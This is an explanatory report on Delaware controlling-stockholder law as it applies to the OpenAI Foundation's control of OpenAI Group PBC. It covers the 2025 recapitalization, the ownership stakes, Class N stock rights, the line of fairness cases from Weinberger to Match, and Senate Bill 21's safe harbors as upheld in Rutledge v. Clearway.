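# The OpenAI Foundation's Duties to Minority Investors under Delaware Controlling-Stockholder Law

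## What the Foundation controls and what investors own

OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT, is a for-profit Delaware corporation. Investors and employees own most of its equity, and Microsoft and the Japanese investment group SoftBank have the largest outside stakes. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, holds about a quarter of the equity or a little less, but it controls the company because it alone appoints the directors.

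Under Delaware law, whoever controls a corporation has a duty not to use that power to enrich itself at the other stockholders' expense. If it does, a court can award damages or undo the deal. The Foundation is an unusual controller because its legal purpose is the charitable mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that surpasses people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. Pursuing that mission could cost the other stockholders a great deal of money, for instance if the Foundation held back a profitable product. Whether they could then win in court is uncertain. No reported ruling addresses the Foundation's duties to OpenAI's investors, so any answer must rely partly on settled law about other companies and partly on prediction.

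### The 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit kept control of it. The subsidiary was a limited liability company (LLC), a form of business that runs largely on a contract among its owners. Its investors had a right to part of the profits rather than ordinary shares, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. Any profit above 100 times their original investment would have gone to the nonprofit.

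In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would have lost control and done charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser. Attorneys general supervise charities for the public, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes the beneficiaries she represents in this case as "all of humanity". After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for the nonprofit to keep control, OpenAI agreed to this in 2025.

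The recapitalization, which exchanged the old interests for new shares, closed on October 28, 2025, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. That morning, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, Delaware approved the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter), which authorizes about 17.9 billion common and 5.5 billion preferred shares. Neither attorney general objected, but both attached conditions. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions. It was published by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, and signed by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups. The campaign still thinks the restructuring is contrary to the charity's mission, though much better than the first proposal.

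A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors have a wider duty than usual. Under Delaware's statute, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. OpenAI Group's public benefit is identical to the Foundation's mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the form as a duty to advance the mission and consider all stakeholders. This is accurate, but it doesn't spell out that the balance includes stockholders' financial interests, which a minority investor would point to in court. The only exception in OpenAI Group's charter is for safety and security issues, on which the directors must consider only the mission.

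### Who owns the equity

By OpenAI's figures, at closing the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the valuation OpenAI then used. On paper this was a large gain for the charity. Not For Private Gain cites 2023 reporting that put the nonprofit's equity in the old subsidiary at about 2%, though the nonprofit also had the right to profits above the caps, which outsiders cannot value well. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

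The percentages have moved since then because OpenAI has sold many new shares. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money (*OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体). SoftBank took $30 billion of the round. It agreed to pay in three equal parts, at a price that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It made the last payment on October 1, 2026. By then it had invested $64.6 billion in total for a stake of about 13%, according to *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), from the Chinese business site 每经网.

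Microsoft's current stake is less certain. An article reposted on bubbles.town uses Microsoft's accounts to March 31, 2026 and gives about 27%, counting all convertible shares as converted. By then Microsoft had paid in $11.8 billion, less than a fifth of what SoftBank has paid for a stake half the size. *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, on the Polish site CentrumXP, also gives 27%, based on the annual report for the year to June 2026, and values the stake at $135 billion. But $135 billion is 27% of $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation in October 2025, so the percentage may well date from then too.

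The funding round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it, so a holder who bought nothing in the round should have kept roughly 86% of its former percentage. SoftBank's reported stake is consistent with this estimate. SoftBank held about 11% after a payment in December 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Dilution reduces that to 9.4%, and the new $30 billion buys another 3.5%, for a total of about 13%, the stake SoftBank now reports.

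| Holder | At closing, October 2025 | Latest reported figure | Estimate after the $122 billion round |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 26% (October 2025) | about 22% |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | about 27% (March 2026) | about 23% |
| SoftBank | part of the 47% | about 13% (October 2026) | about 13% |
| Employees and all other investors | the rest of the 47% | no single figure | about 42% |

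The estimates assume that the closing percentages still held just before the round and that neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought or sold shares, so they could be off by a percentage point or two. Amazon and Nvidia have also invested, but reliable percentages for them are harder to find; at the round's price, every $10 billion bought a little under 1.2% of the company. OpenAI is now seeking up to $20 billion in a further round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). That round would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than half a percentage point.

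Corporate lawyers call all stockholders other than the controller "the minority", even though OpenAI Group's minority investors together own more than three-quarters of the equity. These investors don't all hold the same kind of stock. In 2026 SoftBank bought preferred shares, which turn into common shares if the company lists, although OpenAI describes all its equity holders as owning "the same type of traditional stock". In most venture-backed companies, preferred holders are paid first in a sale, so their interests can differ from those of an employee with common stock.

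### What Class N stock carries

In an ordinary Delaware corporation the stockholders elect the board, and a holder with 22% of the votes could easily be outvoted. The Foundation does not face that risk because its control comes from the Class N common stock, a separate class of shares that only it holds. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and also a power to remove them, as long as it keeps the stock. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give the stock up.

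Class N also comes with vetoes. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to do any of six things:

1. amend its corporate governance guidelines;
2. amend the article of the charter that states the mission;
3. agree to or complete a sale of material assets, or a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in venture finance usually means a merger or sale that pays stockholders out as if the company had wound up;
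4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue any other stock with a vote on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B common stock in acquisitions and for authorizing more Class B;
6. change the charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately.

The last three items protect the Class N stock. Without them, OpenAI Group could greatly weaken the Foundation's power over appointments by creating a rival class of voting shares. The third matters most to investors because selling the company, one of the usual ways for them to get their money out, requires the Foundation's consent.

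The Foundation has no veto over budgets, borrowing, prices, the choice of chief executive, a stock market listing or the sale of new shares that carry no vote on directors. On such matters it has to work through the directors it appoints, who have duties of their own. It does have some direct rights under separate contracts, which let its Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model and require OpenAI Group to supply the Foundation with research, services and staff time. Still, Not For Private Gain calls the new arrangement a "significant downgrade" from the old one, under which the nonprofit managed the commercial company directly.

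The California Attorney General has a further check on the Foundation that investors do not. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in OpenAI Group's mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, but it leaves time to go to court, and the attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the plan.

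### What the other stockholders can do

OpenAI's own account of its structure mentions only the Foundation's power to replace directors. The California agreement, which is worded more carefully, calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole," but not its power to remove them. This is because Article V of the charter, as Not For Private Gain reports, also lets holders of two-thirds of the stock remove a director. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve-month period.

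After the recapitalization, the Foundation had eight directors. Seven of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board; the exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Investors could have removed two of those seven in a year, and the Foundation would have chosen both replacements. Investors can therefore remove a director they dislike but cannot appoint one they prefer, and removing a majority would have taken more than a year.

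The two-thirds vote needed to remove a director is also hard to reach if the Foundation opposes the removal. These figures assume that every share has one vote, with preferred shares counted as if converted. At closing, the other holders had 74% of the votes, so about nine-tenths of those votes would have had to favor removal. With the Foundation at about 22%, the others have nearly 78% and would need about 86% of those votes. On the same estimates, they could not remove a director without Microsoft, because the remaining holders have only about 55% of all votes. They would also fall short without SoftBank, but only by about two points, so a modest change in ownership could make SoftBank's support unnecessary.

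Each new funding round makes removal slightly easier unless the Foundation buys enough shares to maintain its percentage stake. If that stake ever exceeded one-third, the Foundation could by itself block any removal.

The campaign Not For Private Gain argues that this right weakens the Foundation's control, because stockholders could use it to remove directors who seem too devoted to the mission. It concedes that the annual limit prevents the worst abuse, in which investors dismiss every new appointee at once. An investor would more likely see the right as a narrow safeguard. Both views are plausible. The limit allows few removals, but a credible threat to remove one or two directors may be enough to influence a board of seven, even if no vote ever takes place.

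### The duties that come with control

A fiduciary duty is an obligation to use power over other people's property or affairs for their benefit. Corporate directors owe one because they manage money that ultimately belongs to others. Delaware courts divide it into a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and to put the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own interests and those of anyone else they serve. The duty of care requires them to gather the relevant information and consider it before deciding. Directors breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, so they can make a bad decision without being liable.

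Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a business decision if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal conflict. For example, if OpenAI Group's board spent $50 billion on data centers that turned out to be useless, a stockholder who sued would almost certainly lose. The rule would not protect the directors in the same way if they owned the company that sold the data centers.

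Ordinary stockholders owe no fiduciary duties to one another, so Microsoft may vote its shares in OpenAI Group for wholly selfish reasons. A controlling stockholder, whose votes or appointment rights let it decide who runs the corporation, does owe such duties. The law makes it answerable for how it uses its position because directors have a reason to please a stockholder who can dismiss them. The Foundation's equity alone would not make it a controller, but its right to choose the whole board does, and it would be surprising if a court held otherwise.

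Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The agreement also provides for yearly training of people who sit on both boards, which at the start was nearly everyone, so that their duties run "to the mission, not to private or other interests". Read literally, that phrase would leave no room for investors, but the agreement cannot by itself cancel duties owed to OpenAI Group's stockholders under Delaware corporate law. It is a contract between OpenAI and a state official, which investors did not sign and which by its own terms applies only to the parties.

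### Why the question became live in 2025

Before the recapitalization, an investor would have had a much weaker legal case. Delaware's LLC statute allows the owners' agreement to restrict or even eliminate fiduciary duties, so an investor in an LLC gets roughly the protection it bargained for. The only protection the agreement cannot remove is the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a narrow rule that stops a party from using a gap in the contract's wording to defeat its evident purpose.

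OpenAI's investors had bargained for little protection. The old operating agreement warned them prominently that they might lose everything, that they should view the investment in the spirit of a donation, and that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. A warning does not by itself waive investors' rights, and whether the agreement did so depends on its operative clauses. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain described the agreement as going further and giving the directors a primary fiduciary duty to advance the mission above all else. When the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit. Such a suit would have been difficult to win under a contract of that kind.

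Unlike an LLC, a Delaware corporation cannot abolish the duty of loyalty altogether. Its charter may shield directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for breaches of loyalty, acts in bad faith or improper personal benefits. The charter can also narrow the duty of loyalty in one respect, by renouncing the company's claim to particular business opportunities in advance.

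When OpenAI changed its legal form, it replaced a contract that put the mission first with a body of law that protects stockholders by default. The same May 2025 letter warned, from the charity's side, that directors of a PBC have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter changes the default. The charter now does so only for safety and security. Investors also gained financially, since ordinary shares with no cap replaced their capped profit rights. OpenAI said it made the change because it needed a structure in which it could raise capital and keep talented staff, and an investor putting in $30 billion would understandably prefer shares to something like a donation.

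In March 2025, Delaware amended its corporation statute to make controllers' duties easier to satisfy. The recapitalization closed seven months later, so OpenAI's investors gained the protections of corporate law after the state had reduced them.

### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI Group is still a private company, but it has started the process of going public. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose staff can review it before the public sees it. OpenAI said that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), an Associated Press report. The month before, a judge dismissed Elon Musk's suit to reverse the conversion after a jury found that Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued too late.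 The dismissal removed one legal obstacle to going public, but the case did not settle what the Foundation owes to stockholders.

The expected listing date has since slipped. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of being ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December 1 the expected date was the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reported, and OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion after investors showed less interest than hoped. It had raised about $11 billion of the new total (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*).

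The Foundation would keep control after a listing, because its Class N rights last as long as it holds the stock. The minority investors today are mostly employees and large institutions that could negotiate terms before they invested. A listing would add members of the public who bought a few shares and had no say in the charter. They could also join a two-thirds vote against a director, but that majority would become harder to assemble as shares spread among people who rarely vote.

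## How Delaware law reviews a controlling stockholder's dealings

An investor who sued the Foundation would most likely do so in the Delaware Court of Chancery, where judges decide corporate disputes without a jury and the losing side can appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. The judge would first have to choose a standard of review, and that choice often decides the case because it determines how closely the court examines a decision and who has to prove what.

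The business judgment rule is the most lenient standard of review, and entire fairness is the strictest. Under entire fairness, the defendant must normally prove that both the process and the price were fair. Enhanced scrutiny falls between the two. Courts apply it mainly in disputes over votes and takeovers, and they examine whether the decision-maker had a proper aim and used reasonable means.

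The strict standard is expensive for a defendant even if the deal was fair. As the Delaware Supreme Court noted in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), entire fairness can depend on many disputed facts, so these suits often survive a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a case on the complaint alone. The defendant then has to hand over documents, pay experts and perhaps go to trial, and many would rather settle.

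### Weinberger's test of fairness

Delaware courts normally trust directors, and stockholders who have no personal interest in a corporate deal, to approve it. When a controller deals with its own company, neither group is fully reliable, because the directors may owe their seats to the controller and the other stockholders may fear what it will do if they refuse. The courts therefore make the controller prove that the deal was fair.

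The modern test comes from *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and bought out the remaining stockholders at $21 a share. Two Signal executives who also sat on UOP's board had used UOP's information to write a study for Signal. The study found that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed a judgment in Signal's favor, and a main reason was that the study had been concealed from UOP's other directors. Most of the Foundation's directors also joined OpenAI Group's board, so they could likewise find themselves on both sides of a deal between the two.

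Fairness has two parts under *Weinberger*. Fair dealing concerns the process: who started the deal and when, how the two sides structured and negotiated it, what the directors knew, and how the directors and stockholders came to approve it. Fair price concerns the economics, including the company's assets, earnings, market value and prospects. The judge considers the two parts together, so a bad process tends to cast doubt on the price.

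The court also abandoned an earlier rule that a controller must show a business purpose for such a merger. Courts look instead at how the controller treated the minority. By the same logic, the Foundation could not prove a deal fair merely by showing that the money would go to a good cause.

In *Weinberger*, the court suggested that the result might have been entirely different if UOP had appointed a committee of outside directors to bargain with Signal at arm's length. This remark had a large influence on later practice, as lawyers planning such deals began to use these committees.

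### From Lynch to Match

Companies came to use two protections. One is a special committee of independent directors who negotiate on the company's behalf. The other is a vote in which most of the stockholders other than the controller must approve the deal. In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that an informed minority vote shifts the burden of proof, so the plaintiff must show that the deal was unfair. The court did not yet decide what legal effect a committee would have.

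The court took up that question nine years later in *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems, Inc.* (1994). The French-owned company Alcatel held 43.3% of Lynch, a maker of telephone equipment, and had chosen five of its eleven directors. In 1986 Alcatel proposed that Lynch merge with an Alcatel affiliate, but a committee of three independent Lynch directors refused. Alcatel then offered $14 a share in cash for the stock it didn't own, raised this in steps to $15.50, and told the committee it was ready to make a hostile offer at a lower price. The committee gave in and accepted the $15.50 offer.

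Alcatel argued that it was not a controller, because it owned less than half the stock. The court answered that a minority stockholder is a controller if it actually dominates the company, and found that Alcatel did. According to Lynch's chief executive, an Alcatel director told the Lynch board, "You have to do what we tell you." The board then declined to renew its top managers' contracts, although two of the three independent directors favored renewal. It also dropped an acquisition that the chief executive considered extremely important.

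The court held that a committee's approval, like a minority vote, moves the burden of proof to the plaintiff but leaves entire fairness as the test. Holland quoted an earlier Chancery decision to explain why. The controller will still be in charge after the vote, so minority stockholders may fear that if they vote no, it will stop dividends or force them out later at a worse price. A court can never be sure that such fears played no part. The burden stayed on Alcatel because the committee, under threat of a lower hostile offer, had not bargained at arm's length. Alcatel met that burden when the case went back to Chancery, which shows that a controller can pass the entire fairness test, though it is a hard one.

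After *Lynch*, a controller had little reason to use both protections, because the second brought it no further legal benefit. The Delaware Supreme Court changed this in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014). The controller held 43.4% and, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp* (2014), committed in its first proposal not to proceed without both a committee's approval and a minority vote. The court held that the business judgment rule applies to a buyout made on those terms. The committee had to be independent, free to choose its own advisers, able to reject the deal definitively, and careful in negotiating the price. The vote had to be informed and uncoerced. Because the controller promised both protections at the outset, it could not later offer a vote in exchange for a lower price.

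*M&F Worldwide* was about buyouts, in which minority stockholders lose their shares. It was unclear whether a controller also needed both protections for other dealings with its company, such as a loan, a lease or a reorganization. The question reached the Delaware Supreme Court in a suit over the separation of the dating business Match from its parent, IAC. *Controllers* (2024), a post on DealLawyers.com, reports that the Court of Chancery had found in 2022 that the deal met the *M&F Worldwide* conditions. On appeal, the defendants also argued that one protection should be enough because nobody was being squeezed out.

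The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in April 2024. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Two-Condition MFW Roadmap to Obtain Business Judgment Review* (2024), courts start with entire fairness review whenever a controller stands on both sides of a transaction and gets a benefit that the other stockholders don't share in proportion. Using one protection shifts the burden of proof, but the business judgment rule applies only if the controller uses both. The court also required every committee member to be independent, as Dechert's *In Long-Awaited Match Decision, Delaware Supreme Court Expands MFW Requirements* (2024) notes. A single conflicted member could therefore deprive the controller of business judgment review.

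The ruling mattered most to companies that regularly deal with their controllers. If a parent company rented offices to its subsidiary, it could now either ask the subsidiary's other stockholders to vote on the lease or risk a long lawsuit over the rent.

### What Senate Bill 21 changed

Less than a year later, the Delaware legislature overrode *Match* with Senate Bill 21. The bill passed the senate 20–0 and the house 32–7, and the governor signed it in March 2025. It rewrote section 144 of the corporation statute, which until then had dealt only with the conflicts of directors and officers. The new section contains several safe harbors, although the Delaware Supreme Court had written in *Weinberger* that there was "no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware."

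If a transaction meets the conditions of a safe harbor, the court cannot award damages or grant equitable relief, such as an order to stop or undo the deal, for breach of fiduciary duty. The protection covers the directors and officers as well as the controller. Section 144 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* covers deals with directors and officers in subsection (a), most deals with a controller in subsection (b), and going-private deals, in which the controller buys out the other stockholders, in subsection (c). A controlling stockholder transaction can be a deal between the company and its controller or an act that gives the controller a benefit not shared with stockholders generally.

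For any controller transaction other than a going-private deal, one of three routes is enough. The committee route has these conditions:

- The board must expressly give the committee authority to negotiate the deal, or oversee the negotiation, and to reject it.
- The committee must have at least two members, and the board must have determined that each is disinterested, meaning free of any material interest in the deal and of any material relationship with someone who has one.
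- All members must know the material facts, including what the controller stands to gain.
- A majority of the disinterested directors on the committee must approve or recommend the deal, in good faith and without gross negligence.

These terms are easier to meet than those in *Match*. Suppose a board forms a committee of three and a judge later finds that one member had close ties to the controller. Under *Match*, that finding would have disqualified the committee. Under section 144, the safe harbor still holds if the other two approved the deal, because the Delaware Supreme Court reads the statute to require approval only from a majority of the members whom the reviewing court considers disinterested. Section 144 also does not expressly require that the committee be free to choose its own advisers, although a committee that took no advice on a complex deal might face a claim of gross negligence.

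The minority-vote route has fewer conditions:

- When the deal goes to the stockholders, its terms must make it conditional on approval or ratification by the disinterested stockholders.
- The vote must be informed and uncoerced.
- A majority of the votes that disinterested stockholders cast must be in favor.

The legislature relaxed the earlier rule here too. Under *M&F Worldwide*, the controller had to promise the vote before bargaining began, but section 144 lets it settle the price first and make the deal conditional on the vote when it submits the deal to stockholders. Approval also requires only a majority of the votes the minority casts, so if holders of half the minority's shares vote, slightly more than a quarter of the minority's shares can approve the deal.

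The last route is to show that the transaction was fair to the corporation and its stockholders. Section 144 doesn't define fairness or say who has to prove it. Courts will probably keep *Weinberger*'s test and leave the burden of proof on the controller, because the controller is claiming the protection.

A going-private deal needs approval from both the committee and the minority stockholders, or else proof of fairness. For a listed company, federal securities rules determine which deals count. For a private company such as OpenAI Group, section 144 defines a going-private deal as a controller transaction in which all or substantially all of the disinterested stockholders' shares are bought, cancelled or converted while the controller keeps its own. The definition includes recapitalizations and charter amendments, so it could apply even though the Foundation is very unlikely to buy everyone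 out at OpenAI's current valuation. If the Foundation tried to turn investors' shares back into capped profit rights while leaving its own stock unchanged, it would probably need both approvals.

| Rule | Neither protection | Committee or minority vote | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lynch* (1994), cash-out mergers | Controller must prove fairness | Plaintiff must prove unfairness | Plaintiff must prove unfairness |
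| *M&F Worldwide* (2014), buyouts | Controller must prove fairness | Plaintiff must prove unfairness | Business judgment rule |
| *Match* (2024), any deal with a special benefit for the controller | Controller must prove fairness | Plaintiff must prove unfairness | Business judgment rule |
| Section 144 (2025), going-private deals | Protected only if fair | Protected only if fair | Safe harbor |
| Section 144 (2025), other controller transactions | Protected only if fair | Safe harbor | Safe harbor |

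The safe harbors have limits. Even if a committee has approved a deal, anyone with a right to sue can seek equitable relief on the ground that the deal violated the corporation statute, the company's charter or bylaws, or an agreement with or order of a governmental authority. Courts can also still issue injunctions against devices meant to block a takeover or a change in the board, and hold people liable for knowingly helping directors breach their duties.

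This provision may matter more at OpenAI than at most companies. OpenAI's charter contains unusual terms, including the public benefit and the safety clause, and its agreement with the California Attorney General appears to be the kind of governmental agreement the statute covers. A deal that violated the charter or the agreement could be open to challenge even if a committee had carefully approved it. However, the provision only preserves existing rights, and investors are not parties to the California agreement.

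### Whether the Foundation is a controlling stockholder

These rules apply to the Foundation only if it is a controlling stockholder. Section 144 now provides the exclusive definition of that term. A person qualifies by meeting any one of three tests, and the holdings of its affiliates and associates count as its own.

A person meets the **majority-of-votes test** by owning or controlling most of the voting power in the election of directors, or in the election of those directors who hold a majority of the board's votes. The person's share of the equity doesn't matter. The Foundation very likely meets this test through its Class N stock. A small doubt remains because one of the Foundation's vetoes has an exception for Class B shares, which suggests that Class B may also carry some vote on directors.

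A person is a controlling stockholder if it has a right, "by contract or otherwise," to have nominees of its choosing elected to a majority of the board's seats, or to seats that carry a majority of the board's votes. The Foundation chooses every director, so it clearly meets this test regardless of how many votes other shares carry.

A person can be a controlling stockholder by having at least one-third of the voting power in director elections and the power to exercise managerial authority over the business, if the combination is equivalent to majority control. Legislators wrote this test for cases like Alcatel's. The Foundation would fail it if its votes were counted by its equity, but it is a controlling stockholder anyway because it meets another test.

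The older case law would lead to the same conclusion. In its 2025 *Oracle* decision, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that a stockholder with more than half of a company's stock is presumed to control the company because it holds "the levers of power within the corporation". The most important of those levers is the power to choose directors, which the charter gives the Foundation.

A controller's duties matter more when its equity stake is small. Suppose the Foundation caused OpenAI Group to overpay it by $1 billion. With the 26% stake that OpenAI reported, the Foundation would bear $260 million of the loss through its shares and gain $740 million overall. A controller with 90% of the equity would gain only $100 million from the same overpayment. If courts judged control by equity alone, the controllers with the strongest incentive to exploit the minority would escape these duties.

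Under this definition, Microsoft is not a controlling stockholder, because it has no vote on who becomes a director and holds less than a third of the equity. This is true even though its stake is about as large as the Foundation's and it has been OpenAI's main commercial partner. Before 2025, an investor could have argued that Microsoft had taken control of one particular deal, since *Oracle* recognized control over a specific transaction. Section 144 now rules out most of that argument. Microsoft and SoftBank would probably not form a "control group" either. That would require an agreement or understanding that gave them together the same control the statute requires of a single holder.

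The investors' power to remove directors is the best reason to doubt that the Foundation is in control. Under the default rule in section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, only the holders of the class of stock that elected a director can remove that director without cause. OpenAI Group's charter departs from this rule by giving holders of two-thirds of the stock a limited right to remove directors.

That power almost certainly doesn't change the answer. A person meets the statutory test if they can put a majority of directors on the board, even if others can also remove those directors. The Foundation would also fill any seat that investors emptied. The removal power would matter more under the one-third test, where a court has to decide whether someone's influence amounts to majority control.

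The label brings the Foundation a benefit as well as burdens, because it can use the safe harbors that the legislature wrote for controllers.

### Rutledge v. Clearway

The constitutionality of the new section 144 was in doubt for its first eleven months. Stockholders challenged it in three derivative suits (suits brought on a corporation's behalf), according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). The case that reached the Delaware Supreme Court concerned Clearway Energy, Inc., which had bought an interest related to an Idaho wind project from its majority stockholder, Clearway Energy Group. The parties priced the deal at $107 million and closed it at $117 million. A committee approved the deal, but most of the board that chose the committee had conflicts, and the public stockholders never voted on it.

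Thomas Drew Rutledge, a stockholder, sued the majority stockholder and the former chief executive six weeks after the governor signed the bill, alleging that Clearway had overpaid. Under *Match*, the committee's approval would at best have shifted the burden of proof. Under the new law, it could defeat the claim. Rutledge therefore also asked the court to strike the law down. Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Court of Chancery sent two questions straight to the Delaware Supreme Court:

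1. Did the legislature unconstitutionally take away Chancery's equity jurisdiction when it barred damages and equitable relief for deals within a safe harbor?
2. Did it unconstitutionally destroy existing claims when it applied the safe harbors to deals made before the law?

Governor Matt Meyer joined the case to defend the law, and the State of Delaware (2025) filed a brief in his name. On February 27, 2026, all five justices answered no to both questions.

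On the first, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2025), filed for Rutledge, relied heavily on the state constitution's grant of power to the Court of Chancery. Fiduciary duties come from the body of law called equity. In *DuPont v. DuPont* (1951), the Delaware Supreme Court had held that the legislature cannot cut Chancery's equity jurisdiction below what it was in 1792, and that this limit protects the jurisdiction from "the vagaries of legislative whim." Rutledge argued that a court that can hear a claim but can't grant a remedy has lost part of its jurisdiction.

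The justices accepted the principle but found that it did not apply to Senate Bill 21. The statute in *DuPont* would have sent abandoned spouses' claims for support to a family court whose remedy was inadequate. Under Senate Bill 21, Rutledge could still sue in Chancery, which would still decide whether the committee had met the statutory conditions. The legislature had changed the rules for deciding who wins, which the court considered a normal legislative function.

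History supported this reading. In 1986, after the court had held directors personally liable for gross negligence, the legislature let companies shield them from damages for such errors. In *Glassman v. Unocal Exploration* (2001), the court gave effect to a statute that allows certain quick mergers and held that minority stockholders could not challenge them as unfair. Rutledge conceded that a ruling in his favor would probably overturn *Glassman*. It would also have put several other parts of the corporation statute at risk, and a court that presumes laws constitutional was unlikely to accept that result.

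The second question depended on whether Rutledge's claim was already property protected by the constitution, which the court doubted. A claim that has arisen can be property, but nobody has a property right in the continuation of a favorable legal rule, and Rutledge could still sue under the new rule. Even if he had lost something he owned, the justices thought the law served a permissible purpose and so satisfied due process. The legislature had also made its intention plain by exempting only cases completed or pending by February 17, 2025, the day the bill was introduced.

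The first answer matters far more than the second to OpenAI's investors because their shares postdate the law. They can't expect a Delaware court to strike down the safe harbors as unconstitutional, but they can still argue about what the conditions mean, which the justices said little about. The justices did not decide whether Clearway's committee was adequate or discuss the provision that preserves suits over breaches of the charter.

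*Delaware's Revised DGCL § 144* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by lawyers at Raines Feldman Littrell, raises a practical concern about that provision. Delaware judges have long told stockholders to investigate before suing, but the deal has often closed by the time stockholders finish investigating. If the safe harbor has removed most claims for damages, a stockholder may need to sue sooner and ask for an injunction. That usually requires posting a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Courts can set a token amount, but a larger bond could keep smaller investors out of court, while being less of an obstacle for Microsoft or SoftBank.

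### The dispute over the amendments

Supporters of Senate Bill 21 mostly appeal to predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents the law as a repair after *Match* had extended entire fairness review and unsettled companies. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* credits it with "much needed certainty" and a clear roadmap for dealmakers. The argument is strongest for everyday dealings. A controlled company may sign many contracts with its controller, most of them sensible, and can hardly hold a stockholder vote on each. Without a vote, any of these contracts can lead to a suit that survives a motion to dismiss and settles for more than the claim is worth. Stockholders bear part of the cost of such suits, even though the suits are meant to protect them.

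Supporters of the law also fear that corporations will leave Delaware for other states, a prospect lawyers have nicknamed "DExit." *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, lists *Rutledge* among several recent steps that protect the state's pro-business reputation. It is hard to know how many companies would have left without the law. The threat of departures is also weaker evidence for the law than it seems, because a company's directors and controller usually decide where it incorporates, and they may prefer a state with weaker duties even if other stockholders would not.

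Neff, Gerber and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that opponents called the bill unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware law. They lost the constitutional argument, but their policy objection remains. Faruqi & Faruqi's *DExit Averted?* (2026) describes a shift of power from stockholders who sue to boards and controllers. The reasoning in *Lynch* supports this objection. A controller that picks the directors also has a say, at least indirectly, in who sits on the committee, and it will still be there after the deal. The minority vote was the only protection that didn't depend on people the controller had put in place, and it is now optional for most deals.

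The firms that praise the law mostly advise companies, while Bernstein Litowitz and Faruqi & Faruqi represent stockholders who sue them, so both sides have a financial stake. But corporate law professors filed briefs on both sides of *Rutledge*, so fees don't fully explain the disagreement. The critics are right on the narrow point that the law weakened minority protection, because it made optional a vote that controllers would rather avoid. Whether the change was justified depends on how often committees bargain as hard as unrelated parties would, and on how many of the suits that *Match* allowed would have had merit.

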